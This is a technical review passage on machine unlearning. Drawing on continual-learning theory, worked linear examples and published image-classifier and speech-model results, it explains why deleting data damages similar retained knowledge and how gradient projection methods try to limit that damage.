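The looseness of the bound cannot fully explain the disagreement, because with one example of length 1 in each task and no penalty on parameter size, the bound and the forgetting both equal cos²θ · r², where r is the residual. Substituting the worst-case residual, r = sin θ, gives the formula from Evron and colleagues, cos²θ · sin²θ. The remaining disagreement is about how the residual changes as the tasks become more alike. If it stays the same, forgetting rises with alignment, as Doan and colleagues say. But if the tasks agree, a model that has learned one already nearly fits the other, so the residual shrinks. Doan and colleagues also note that a residual of zero means no forgetting.

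The table shows that the amount of overwriting depends heavily on the targets. In each case, the model starts from zero, learns the old example and then learns the new one. The third column gives the worst case under the assumptions of Evron and colleagues, and the last two columns give the results of the same calculation with fixed targets.

| Angle | Overlap (cos θ) | Forgetting, worst case with a small shared solution | Forgetting, both targets 1 | Forgetting, old target 1 and new target −1 |
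|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.0002 | 3.82 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.46 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal targets, forgetting stays low, peaking at about 0.06 at 60 degrees. With opposite targets, it increases with overlap until the new answer replaces the old one at full overlap.

The last column also shows why the limit on the length of w* matters. At 10 degrees, one model can fit the two opposite targets, but its parameter vector must have a length of about 11, because the output must change from 1 to −1 between two almost identical inputs. At 0 degrees, no model can fit both. The reassuring result for similar tasks therefore requires a shared solution that is also small, which in a linear model means that similar inputs have similar answers. Deletion often breaks this condition, because the forget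 set needs a new answer while similar retained examples keep the old one.

In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) derive upper bounds on forgetting for a broader class of models that see each example only once. They measure the difference between two tasks by the squared distance between their best parameter settings, and a larger distance never lowers their bounds. They point out that upper bounds of this kind cannot capture a rise and fall in actual forgetting, and they cite an exact calculation for linear models (Lin and colleagues, 2023) in which a larger distance can reduce forgetting. They also define forgetting as movement away from the old task's best parameters, but the parameters of an overparameterized model can move a long way in the null space without changing any output on the old examples.

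*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) provides weak evidence against the projection analysis. Steele studied LoRA, which adapts a large model by training small matrices added to its fixed weights, and fitted a law in which forgetting increases with the smallest principal angle between tasks, so that orthogonal tasks interfere most. On synthetic tasks, the fit had a correlation of 0.994. On real photographs, however, larger angles went with less forgetting (a correlation of −0.51), and the correlation was positive only in a separate analysis of individual layers. Steele attributes the conflict to differences in task difficulty. The law is also hard to reconcile with its own derivation, in which the main source of interference disappears when the new update is orthogonal to the old gradients.

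### Intermediate similarity in trained networks

Experiments had already suggested that forgetting peaks between the two extremes. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) begins with two results that seem to contradict each other. When an image classifier learned to tell apart two animals or two objects and was then trained on another pair, it forgot less if the new pair came from the same category as the first. But when a classifier learned two animals and two objects together and was then trained on a new pair of one type, it forgot more about the old classes of that type than about the others.

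Their explanation is that the networks had learned different representations. A classifier trained only on animals hasn't learned to represent objects differently from animals, so even a task about objects overlaps with what it has learned. Both new tasks are then fairly similar to the old one, and the pair of objects, which is less similar, does more damage. A classifier trained on both types has learned to separate them, so a task about objects has little effect on what it learned about animals. The same pair of tasks can therefore be moderately similar for one network and very different for another. This may be one reason similarity in meaning predicted collateral damage so unevenly in the deletion experiments.

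To vary similarity more smoothly, Ramasesh and colleagues blended the images and labels of the old task with those of a dissimilar new one. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. They reduced forgetting by adding a third class to the network's initial training, made up of images from outside both tasks, to encourage the network to represent unfamiliar images differently. In their simplified model, where only the last layer learns after the first task, the change in an old output is again limited by the product of the overlap between old and new features and the size of the loss gradient on the new data. For squared error, that gradient equals the residual up to sign.

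Networks in practice learn new features as they train, an important process that the lazy regime leaves out. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) analysed small networks that do learn features. They trained a "student" network to imitate one "teacher" network and then another, and varied the similarity of the tasks by changing the angle between the teachers' input weights. The student had two hidden neurons and each teacher had one, so the student had room for both tasks. It also kept separate output weights for each task. Forgetting was again worst at intermediate angles. Lee and colleagues suggest that when the teachers are orthogonal, the student can more easily devote a different neuron to each.

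Lee and colleagues then simulated wider networks to separate similarity in the features two tasks use from similarity in how the output combines those features. Sorting digits into odd and even and sorting them into high and low could use the same features, but would combine them differently. Counting blue squares and counting red circles needs different features, but the same final step. Peak forgetting during training was lowest for tasks with different features and the same final step, while forgetting at the end of training was lowest for identical tasks. Very similar tasks could do considerable damage early on that further training repaired, so the measured effect of similarity depends on when training stops.

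Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simple program that learned routes through graphs without a neural network. Similarity on its own had no statistically significant effect.

### Which kind of similarity matters?

A later theory replaces the single idea of similarity with two quantities. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, study deep networks in the limit of infinite width. In a simplified version of their theory, which treats the hidden layers as fixed, forgetting of the old task right after the new one is

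F = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule).

F is the squared error on the old training data divided by the squared size of the old targets. γ_RF measures the extent to which the features that matter for the answers lie in the subspace the tasks share. γ_rule measures how similarly the tasks use those shared features. Shan and colleagues call the difference between γ_RF and γ_rule conflict.

Two tasks with identical inputs have γ_RF = 1. If the targets are also identical, γ_rule is 1 and there is no forgetting. If the targets are unrelated, γ_rule is 0 and F is 2. If they are reversed, γ_rule is −1 and F is 4, as in the top row of the table above. The formula generalizes the same product of overlap and residual, and with one example of length 1 per task it reproduces the last two columns of the table exactly.

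Shan and colleagues tested the formula on tasks made from photographs with random labels of 1, −1 or 0. They varied how many images the tasks shared, how many of the images with nonzero labels they shared, and how many labels switched sign. Conflict predicted forgetting accurately, but the overlap between the inputs, which ignores the labels, did not. The distance between two sets of texts or images may therefore be a poor predictor of damage, since it doesn't measure whether the update pulls shared features in a new direction.

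Tasks with low conflict can still cause forgetting over a longer sequence. Among tasks that caused little forgetting at first, forgetting from similar ones quickly reached its final level, while forgetting from dissimilar ones built up slowly over many tasks.

Preventing forgetting can also make a network worse at the new task. When each task has its own output layer and training strongly penalizes changes to the shared layers, Shan and colleagues find a range of conditions in which the network forgets nothing of the old task, because its internal activations change only in directions that don't affect the old output layer's output. The network also fits every training example of the new task, but its error on unseen examples of that task grows without limit. The range is wider for less similar tasks.

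All these formulas need to know how much the tasks overlap inside the network, and training can change that. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, trained small two-layer networks to place six plants on a circle, once for summer and once for winter. A fixed angle, such as 120 degrees, separated each plant's two positions. The networks then learned six new plants with the same angle, an angle 30 degrees different, or one 180 degrees different. When the angle had shifted by 30 degrees, the networks afterwards applied the new angle to the old plants too. When it had shifted by 180 degrees, they returned to the old angle without interference. (The test cannot detect interference when the angle stays the same.)

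Each plant had its own input, orthogonal to all the others, so a single-layer model could not have transferred learning between the two sets of plants or confused them. The overlap arose in the hidden layer during training. With a small shift, the networks reused the directions they had already learned, which sped up learning but overwrote the old rule. With a large shift, they learned more slowly and put the new plants in separate directions. Human volunteers also showed more interference after the small shift than after the large one, though the difference was less extreme. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also reports interference in another network when the dimensions relevant to two tasks were similar but not identical.

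Holton and colleagues also reproduced the differences between individual people by changing how their networks learned. Networks in the lazy regime kept the tasks more separate and showed less interference and less transfer than networks that learned compact shared features.

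## Why does deletion hurt similar knowledge most?

In continual learning, very similar tasks cause little forgetting as long as they agree, because the residual is then small. Deletion removes this protection because the deletion method sets the residual by requiring a new answer on the forget set. The residual therefore need not shrink as the forget set and its retained neighbours become more alike.

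### An imposed residual

The linear model shows how much this matters. The comparison that follows is a short original calculation, not a published result. Let x_f be a forget input of length 1, and suppose deletion must change the output on it by δ. An update Δθ does this if x_f · Δθ = δ. Any part of the update orthogonal to x_f makes it longer without affecting this output, so the smallest update is

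Δθ = δ x_f.

For a retained input x_r, also of length 1 and at an angle θ to x_f, the output changes by x_r · Δθ = δ cos θ. The squared damage is therefore

δ² cos²θ.

Forgetting in continual learning follows the same formula with the residual in place of δ. But when a small shared solution fits both tasks, the residual is at most sin θ, which gives the curve cos²θ · sin²θ that Evron and colleagues derived.

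| Angle | Worst-case forgetting of an old task | Damage from deletion, with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80° | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

Damage to nearly orthogonal inputs is about the same in both columns. At 10 degrees, deletion does about 33 times as much damage as continual learning. The shapes of the curves matter more than their heights because δ could take any value. Forgetting in continual learning peaks at intermediate similarity, whereas damage from deletion keeps rising until the retained input coincides with the forgotten one.

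These figures measure damage relative to the original model. If the original and retrained models both fit a retained training example exactly, the figures also measure damage on that example relative to the retrained model. In the lazy regime, where gradients replace the inputs, the model's output changes more on a retained example with a long gradient than on one with a shorter gradient at the same angle.

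Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting becomes more likely as tasks align. Their conclusion therefore describes deletion well, because δ is fixed and so the residual stays the same as the overlap grows.

### Gradient ascent and random labels

Dolgova and Stich prove related results for two methods in common use, taking the retrained model as the baseline. They begin with gradient ascent on one deleted example in linear regression. There are more examples than parameters and the targets contain noise, so the trained model has a small error on each example. Every step of gradient ascent multiplies the error on the deleted example by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², where η is the step size. After T steps, the expected squared error on a retained example x_q exceeds the retrained model's by approximately

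(x_q · x_f)² · c · σ², where c = [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1) / ‖x_f‖²]².

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the neglected terms shrink as the number of training examples grows. If all inputs have length 1, the first factor is cos²θ, as in the calculation above, so a retained example with a cosine of 0.9 has nine times the excess error of one with a cosine of 0.3. The factor c is the same for every retained example, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps. With a step size of 0.05, it is about 2.5 after 10 steps and 33 after 20.

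This result depends on the noise. If the model fitted the deleted example perfectly, the gradient of the squared error on that example would be zero and gradient ascent would change nothing. The choice of baseline makes little difference here, because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the retrained model.

Their second result concerns random labelling in an overparameterized linear classifier with two classes. The classifier outputs the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities, which is zero when both are equally likely. If the parameters do not also shrink at each step, every update is a combination of the forget inputs. A retained example's log-odds then change only through the projection of its input onto the span of the forget inputs, called the forget span. With one forget input and all inputs of length 1, the change in the retained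 example's log-odds is cos θ times the change in the forgotten example's, where θ is the angle between the two inputs.

Suppose the forgotten example and two retained ones all start with log-odds of 3, a probability of 95%. Random labels push the forgotten example's log-odds towards zero on average. When they reach zero, the log-odds of a retained example with a cosine of 0.9 have fallen to 0.3, a probability of 57%, while those of one with a cosine of 0.2 have fallen only to 2.4, or 92%.

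Shrinking the parameters pulls the log-odds of every example towards zero, however similar it is to the forget set, and in a long enough run this general decline outweighs the extra damage to similar examples. Damage is therefore concentrated near the forget set only in short runs, which are the usual practice.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for networks. If training makes a network confidently assign a forgotten image to a wrong class, the network will probably assign a retained image with similar activations to that class too. This would explain why random labelling did so badly on their most entangled forget sets.

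### What fine-tuning on retained data cannot repair

Dolgova and Stich show that training on the retained data during unlearning prevents this damage on the retained training examples, but not necessarily on new inputs. They analyse random labelling combined with training on the whole retain set, in the limit where the shrinkage becomes very weak. The final classifier agrees with the retrained classifier on every retained example. If a new input is written as a combination of retained and forgotten examples, the two classifiers' outputs on it differ by the retrained classifier's output on the forgotten part.

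A two-parameter model illustrates this. The retained example A is (1, 0), the forgotten example F is (0.6, 0.8), and the original model gives both log-odds of 2. A new input Q, (0.8, 0.6), lies between them.

| Input | Original model | Retrained model | Random labels alone | Random labels with retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (retained) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| F (forgotten) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
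| Q (new) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.28 | 0.7 |

Training on random labels alone damages both A and Q. Adding the retained data restores A completely, but Q remains 0.9 below the retrained model. The retained data constrains the classifier only through A, which leaves the second parameter free. Training on the random labels changes that parameter to push F to zero, and this also lowers Q because Q shares the direction of the change. Testing only on the retained data would miss the damage to Q.

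The error in this example comes from the target used for F during deletion. The retrained model was not trained on F, but it gives F log-odds of 1.2 because F resembles A. With random labels, the target is zero instead. If the target were 1.2, the parameters would become (2, 0), exactly those of the retrained model, and Q would also be correct. Dolgova and Stich call this conflict between the target and the retrained model's answer "target mismatch".

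The choice of target also changes how damage depends on similarity. Suppose a retained input and a forgotten input have length 1 and are separated by an angle θ, and the original model outputs 1 on both. The simplest model that fits only the retained input outputs cos θ on the forgotten one. If deletion uses this output as its target, it changes the forgotten output by only 1 − cos θ, so the squared damage to the retained input is cos²θ · (1 − cos θ)². The damage is 0.0002 at 10 degrees, 0.04 at 45 degrees and 0.02 at 80 degrees. Close neighbours are then among the safest examples, as they are in continual learning when both tasks have the same answer.

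### When pushing the loss up is the wrong goal

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) independently reaches the same diagnosis for gradient ascent. It first considers forget sets drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without such a set has not seen its examples, so the model's accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on a test set. The paper proves that the chance of a gap of at least g is at most 2·exp(−2mg²) for a forget set of m examples. For 1,000 examples and a gap of 5 percentage points, that is about 1.3%. If a good classifier does badly on a random forget set after deletion, it has probably moved away from the retrained model.

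They then study classifiers trained to lower the average loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set, with a penalty on the size of the parameters. In an extreme case of their formula, every example is identical. Retraining without some of the copies changes nothing, because the remaining copies contain the same information. But in the combined objective, the two average losses cancel and only the penalty remains, so the parameters shrink to zero and deleting a few copies erases everything the model learned.

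The problem can also arise without exact copies. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that when the data divides into mutually orthogonal groups, the method's solution and the retrained model can lie on opposite sides of the original model. This happens, for instance, along a direction in which the forget set has less than its proportional share of the examples. Each step towards the method's solution along that direction moves the model further from the retrained one, so stopping early cannot help.

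Later fine-tuning may not help either. In a small nonlinear example, two of four identical points are deleted. Raising the loss on those two cancels the signal from the two that should stay, so the best decision boundary for the combined objective misclassifies the retained pair. This boundary classifies 10 of the 12 retained points correctly, while retraining would have classified 11 correctly. The boundary is also a local minimum, where small steps cannot improve the fit, so fine-tuning on the retained data can leave the classifier stuck there.

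Experiments on CIFAR-10 compared the predictions of 100 unlearned networks with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings of gradient ascent, with or without training on retained data, either changed the network very little or severely damaged it. A few did better. On one forget set, with 0.2% of the training data, some runs that included retained data brought the predictions closer to those of retrained networks without breaking the network, using about a quarter of the computation that retraining needs.

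### Evidence from image classifiers

Dolgova and Stich looked for the predicted pattern in neural networks. They first deleted the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, using either 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of random labelling, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. With both methods, the digits whose activations were closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy compared with retraining. Deleting a whole class is an easy case, though, because the model doesn't have to keep classifying any images of that class correctly.

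In their main test, Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the couch photographs from CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the parameters would change without the deleted examples. The last row shows their own method.

| Method | Retained couches | Deleted couches | Unseen couches | All test images |
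|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 | 71.5 |
| Random labelling | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data only | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 | 67.6 |
| Local teacher distillation | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 | 70.8 |

Gradient ascent is only 2.5 points less accurate than retraining on the whole test set, but it is 33 points less accurate on the retained couches. On the deleted couches, its accuracy is still 21 points too high. Its accuracy on the two groups is almost the same, so it has made the model worse at recognizing couches in general without distinguishing the photographs to delete from those to keep. Influence unlearning has the same problem, although it is only 0.6 points below retraining on the whole test set.

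Deleting 90% of the couches increased the damage to examples similar to the forget set. The model recognized 32.4% of the retained couches after gradient ascent and 17.6% after influence unlearning, compared with 98.8% after retraining.

Some of these losses come from how the methods were tuned. For each method, Dolgova and Stich looked for settings that kept accuracy above 70% on the retained couches and above 90% on the whole retain set, then chose the one with the lowest accuracy on the deleted couches. If no setting met both conditions, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on the retain set. A gentler setting could have done less damage, but it would also have removed less of the deleted photographs' influence.

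### Borrowing the target from the neighbours

The ideal target is the retrained model's own prediction, but obtaining it would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Local teacher distillation estimates it in four steps:

1. Average the forget set's activations and find the 1,000 retained images whose activations are most similar to that average.
2. Train a small network, the teacher, on those images with their true labels.
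3. Record the probabilities the teacher gives to its three most likely classes for each forgotten image, rescaled to add up to one.
4. Train the original network on the retained data with true labels and on the forgotten images with the teacher's probabilities.

In the theory, a retained example that is similar to a forgotten one is more exposed to damage, but it also better indicates what the retrained model would answer. With one forgotten example and one retained example at an angle θ to it, the upper bound on the remaining error is proportional to sin θ, so the bound shrinks as the two become more similar.

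The teacher recognized 47.9% of the deleted couches, almost the same as the retrained model's 47.4%. The final network's gap from the retrained model averaged 4.9 points across the three couch scores, the smallest of any method tested. The next smallest was 12.4 points. The procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

Two variations help explain why the method works. Teachers trained on 1,000 random retained images recognized only 0.3% of the deleted couch images, and the final network then recognized 20.0%, far too few. This is weaker evidence for locality than it looks, because a random sample of that size from 100 classes contains very few couches. A teacher built on the original network's activations recognized too many, 98.5%, because those activations already reflected the deleted images.

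The method is less convincing for the larger deletion. After 90% of the couches were deleted, the model recognized 75.6% of the retained ones, 23 points below retraining. Fine-tuning on retained data alone produced a model that recognized 92.0% of the retained couches but also 60.2% of the deleted ones, compared with 17.2% for retraining. Dolgova and Stich report a similar advantage for their method on five other classes and on photographs of house numbers. All of these tests used image classifiers, and each forget set came from a single class. A varied forget set might need several teachers.

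Other methods protect similar knowledge without correcting the target. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Kumaran, Unni and colleagues, 2026) chooses which parameters to change based on their importance to both the retained data and the forget set. In eleven CIFAR-10 settings, this reduced damage to a test set of retained images chosen for their similarity to the forgotten ones. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) first deletes the forget set while preserving accuracy on less related retained data, then repairs performance on the closely related examples. Dolgova and Stich's theorem suggests checking such repairs on new inputs too, because agreement on the retained examples does not guarantee agreement on similar inputs.

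### Similar inputs with different answers

If the target decides whether similarity is harmful, a theory of interference needs one measure for inputs and another for answers. Lee and colleagues explored this distinction in simulations, and Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derives a formula for it. In this linear model, a few hidden variables generate both the inputs and the targets of each task. Feature similarity, ρ_a, is the correlation between the ways two tasks turn the hidden variables into inputs. Readout similarity, ρ_b, is the corresponding correlation for targets. After the network learns the second task, its error on the first, as a fraction of an untrained network's error, is on average

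ρ_a² · (1 − 2ρ_aρ_b + ρ_a²).

The first factor is the squared overlap and the second is the average squared residual. When the feature similarity is 0.9, the error is 0.008 if the readouts are identical and 1.47 if they are unrelated. An error above 1 means that the network does worse on the old task than if it had learned nothing. When the feature similarity is zero, the error is zero regardless of the readouts. Hiratani found the same asymmetry in a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits. Changing the answers while keeping the images made the network do worse on the old task than before any training, while scrambling the images and keeping the answers did little harm.

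The worst combination, familiar inputs with unrelated answers, sounds like a description of deletion. To test the comparison, treat the retained neighbours as the old task and the forget set with its new answers as the new one. The match is imperfect because deletion starts from a network that knows both, but this makes little difference when the two sets are very similar and originally had the same answers. At full overlap, the damage to the neighbours, as a fraction of their squared targets, depends on the new answers:

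| New answers on the forget set | Damage to the neighbours |
|---|---|
| The retrained model's predictions | 0 |
| Neutral (zero output) | 1 |
| Unrelated, but as large as the old ones | 2 |
| Reversed | 4 |

Unrelated answers do twice the damage of neutral ones because the neighbours lose their old answers and also learn wrong ones. Hiratani's analysis does not cover negative correlations, so the value for reversed answers comes from the formula of Shan and colleagues, in which forgetting is twice the conflict between tasks. Gradient ascent can do more damage than reversed answers because it has no target at which to stop.

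Deletion therefore becomes the worst case for interference when a method imposes answers that ignore what the retained data implies. With an ideal target, deletion would do almost no harm to closely related knowledge. But that solution only works when the goal is to match a retrained model. A developer removing hazardous biology wants the model to fail on hazardous questions that closely resemble harmless ones, even if a model retrained on the harmless material could answer some of them, so the request itself can conflict with what the retained data implies.

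Conflict also depends on the network's depth. Shan and colleagues compared networks with one to nine hidden layers on standard sequences of image tasks. Deeper networks had less conflict between consecutive tasks and forgot less of the first task after learning the second. The study did not test unlearning, so its results don't show whether depth also protects neighbouring knowledge from deletion.

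### A joint bound on forgetting and retention

A network may have to delete old tasks while it learns new ones. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) analyses this case for certified unlearning, which gives a mathematical guarantee of closeness to retraining. For any set of possible models, the probability that the unlearned model belongs to it must be at most e^ε times the probability for the retrained model, plus a small allowance δ₀, and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. To meet this condition, an algorithm adds random noise to the parameters, with more noise the further they might be from the retrained ones.

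In their setting, the network learns each task with a penalty of strength λ on moving away from its previous parameters. They split the final loss on the retained tasks, above the lowest achievable, into two parts. One is the loss that the network would have had if it had learned only the retained tasks in sequence. The other is the extra loss caused by imperfect deletion and the added noise. The simplest algorithm relies on ordinary forgetting to remove old tasks and adds noise to hide what remains. For this algorithm, they prove

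excess loss ≤ Lγ · (1 + √(2d · ln(1.25/δ₀)) / ε) + E(λ).

L limits how fast the loss can change, d is the number of parameters, and E(λ) bounds the loss from sequential learning. γ bounds the distance from the retrained parameters. Each deleted task adds (L/λ) · qᵏ to γ, where k is the number of retained tasks learned since, q = λ/(λ + μ), and μ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. When μ is positive, q is less than 1, so the influence of a deleted task fades as the network learns others.

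Protecting old knowledge slows this fading. If μ is 1 and the network has learned ten retained tasks since the deleted one, raising λ from 1 to 9 makes the deleted task's contribution to γ about 40 times larger. The setting that best preserves old tasks can therefore be a poor one for deleting them. The effect reverses for the most recent task, because a stronger penalty makes the network learn less of it.

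Hu and colleagues also developed a more precise algorithm that uses stored information about the curvature of the loss to estimate the retrained parameters. They tested both algorithms on CIFAR-100, split into 30 tasks, with a pretrained network in which only the last three layers could change. The final distance from the retrained parameters was 0.0835 with ordinary forgetting and 0.0087 with the more accurate of two curvature estimates. Both took less than a third as long as retraining, but the curvature estimate needed nearly six times as much memory as ordinary forgetting. Deleting the same tasks out of sequence, so that some requests were for tasks learned before those already deleted, roughly doubled the error.

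The noise causes a different kind of collateral damage from the methods above. It has the same strength in every direction of parameter space, so in a linear model it disturbs all inputs of equal length equally, however similar they are to the forget set. The damage can also be large. For the 419,684 trainable parameters in the CIFAR-100 experiment, with ε = 1 and δ₀ = 0.00001, the noise term in the bracket is about 3,100, compared with 1 for the deletion error. The bound averages the loss over all retained tasks and contains no angle between them, so it limits the total damage but doesn't show how much of it falls on the tasks most like the deleted one.

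## Can deletion be confined to unused directions?

In the linear model, an update changes a retained output only through the part of the update that lies along the retained input. Several deletion methods therefore use orthogonal projection to remove that part before each step, leaving only directions the retained examples do not use. The methods differ in which directions they protect, which determines whether retained outputs stay exactly or only nearly the same.

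The idea comes from continual learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's 2017 method kept a few examples of each old task and adjusted any update that would have raised the loss on them. In 2019, Farajtabar and colleagues introduced orthogonal gradient descent, which stores the gradients of the network's outputs on old examples and removes the component of each new update that lies in their span. In 2021, Saha, Garg and Roy published gradient projection memory, which instead stores the main directions of each layer's activations. Deletion methods treat the retained examples as the old tasks and the forget set as the new one.

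### The price of protection

Take a forget input x_f and a retained input x_r, both of length 1 and at an angle θ to each other. Without protection, the smallest update that changes the forgotten output by δ is δx_f, which has length δ. A protected update must be orthogonal to x_r, so we subtract from x_f its component along x_r:

u = x_f − cos θ · x_r.

This vector has length sin θ, and its dot product with x_f is sin²θ. The smallest update that changes the forgotten output by δ and leaves the retained one alone is therefore

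Δθ = δu / sin²θ, which has length δ / sin θ.

If a developer projects the update but keeps the same step size, the forgotten output changes by only sin²θ times as much as it would without projection. The table shows both effects.

| Angle | Length of the protected update, with δ = 1 | Effect of a projected step of unchanged step size |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.0 | 100% |
| 45° | 1.4 | 50% |
| 10° | 5.8 | 3% |
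| 1° | 57 | 0.03% |

At 0 degrees no update works, because the two inputs are identical.

A longer update can do more harm to unprotected inputs. In the two-parameter example from the first section, protecting the retained input B lengthens the update from 0.5 to 0.625 and moves the damage to A, the other retained input, which the shorter update did not affect.

### Projecting out retained gradients

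In a neural network, gradients take the place of the inputs. Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, project with gradients of the loss. Their method, OrthoGrad, repeats five steps:

1. Compute the average loss gradient g on a batch of forget examples.
2. Compute a separate loss gradient for each of k retained examples.
3. Convert these k gradients into an orthonormal basis q₁, …, q_k. The basis vectors have length 1, are at right angles to one another, and have the same span as the gradients.
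4. Subtract the part of g in that span: g⊥ = g − Σ (g · qᵢ) qᵢ.
5. Move the parameters along g⊥, which raises the loss on the forget set, then draw new batches.

The full method also includes ordinary training on the retained batch and changes only LoRA matrices. LoRA makes the separate gradients small enough to hold in memory. For an image transformer, it cuts the trainable parameters from 86 million to 884,000. At four bytes per number, 256 separate gradients then take up about 0.9 gigabytes instead of 88.

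Projecting against the average retained gradient would take less compute, but it protects only the average loss. Suppose two retained examples have loss gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). The update (0.1, −0.1) is orthogonal to the average, yet it raises the first example's loss by about 0.1 and lowers the second's by the same amount.

This difference mattered when Shamsian and colleagues made Whisper-Tiny, a speech recognition model, forget individual speakers. The original model got 11.1% of words wrong on test recordings by other people. Projection against the average gradient raised this error rate to 41.2%, though it varied widely depending on which speaker was deleted. Projection against separate gradients gave 16.4%, and adding training on retained data lowered this to 14.0%. Gradient ascent with training on retained data but no projection gave 85.9%.

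Projection also removed most of the forget gradient. On CIFAR-10, the projected gradient had on average 24% of its original length when the target was a class and 23% when it was a random set of images. The forget gradient was therefore only about 14 and 13 degrees, respectively, from the span of the retained gradients. A protected update must be about four times as long as an unprotected one to have the same first-order effect. This can happen even when the forget gradient does not closely resemble any single retained gradient. For example, the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a cosine of only 0.5 with each of the four axes but lies entirely in their span.

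OrthoGrad's results on images were mixed. It deleted 5,000 random ImageNet photographs from a transformer, stopping when accuracy on them matched the original model's test accuracy of 81.1%. Test accuracy fell only to 78.2%, compared with 75.5% for GDR-GMA, an earlier method that projects average gradients. But on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, OrthoGrad reduced test accuracy from 82.0% to 73.4%, while SCAR, which moves the activations of forgotten images towards those of other classes, kept it at 78.9%.

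### Why the steps must be small

Shamsian and colleagues explain their method geometrically. If the retained gradients are linearly independent, the parameter settings that keep every retained loss at its current value form a smooth surface with d − n dimensions, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of retained examples. At the current position, the projected gradient points along this surface. Following the surface continuously would keep every retained loss constant, but an actual step is straight and leaves the surface wherever the surface curves.

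For example, suppose a retained output is θ₁ + θ₂², both parameters start at zero, and deletion requires raising θ₂ to 1. The gradient of the retained output is initially (1, 0), so raising θ₂ has no first-order effect on it, but raising θ₂ to 1 in a single step changes the output from 0 to 1. If we instead raise θ₂ in ten steps of 0.1 and recompute the gradient before each, the later steps also lower θ₁ to compensate. Each step then changes the retained output by only 0.01, for a total of 0.1. With a hundred steps, the total is 0.01. If we keep using the first gradient, the total is 1 regardless of the number of steps.

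Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, turn this into a bound. For a projected step Δθ,

new retained loss ≤ old retained loss + (C/2) · ‖Δθ‖²,

where C limits how fast the gradient of the retained loss can change. This is a first-order guarantee: projection removes the change proportional to the length of the step but not the change proportional to its square. A protected update at 10 degrees is 5.8 times as long as one at 90 degrees, so if the method takes it in a single step, the bound on the damage is 33 times as large.

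They also prove that the projected gradient lowers the forget objective faster than any other permitted direction for a given step length. With MinNorm-OG, Block and colleagues instead look for a small total change that satisfies the constraint.

Language models are usually trained with Adam, which multiplies each parameter's gradient by a separate factor. This rescaling can undo projection, because a gradient that was orthogonal to the retained ones may no longer be orthogonal afterward. Suppose the retained gradient is (1, 1), the forget gradient is (1, 0), and Adam's factors are 1 and 4. Ordinary projection gives (0.5, −0.5), which Adam rescales to (0.5, −2). The dot product of this vector with the retained gradient is −1.5, so the step changes the retained loss.

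Zhou and colleagues' method, GU, corrects for this by giving each parameter its own weight in the dot product. If the weights equal Adam's factors, the projected gradient in the example is (0.8, −0.2), which Adam turns into (0.8, −0.8), orthogonal to the retained gradient. But the published algorithm uses the squares of the factors as weights, which leaves a dot product with the retained gradient of about 0.7, compared with 1 without projection. A comparison elsewhere in the paper lists the factors themselves as the weights, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

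### Protecting activations instead

Projection can also be exact for steps of any size. A linear layer multiplies its input activations x by a weight matrix W. The gradient of the loss with respect to that matrix is an outer product:

gradient = b xᵀ.

Here b is the backward signal, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs. The gradient's entry in row i and column j is bᵢxⱼ. If b is (2, −1) and x is (1, 0, 3), the rows are (2, 0, 6) and (−1, 0, −3), both multiples of the input. *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives this for a classifier with one output, where b is the prediction minus the label.

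If the layer takes a step of size η against the gradient from a forget input x_f, its output on a retained input x_r changes by

−η b (x_f · x_r).

Interference within the layer therefore depends on the dot product of the two activations. Suppose the update uses only the part of x_f that is orthogonal to every retained activation. The weight change ΔW then sends each retained activation to zero, and

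(W + ΔW) x_r = W x_r.

This equality is exact, however large ΔW is.

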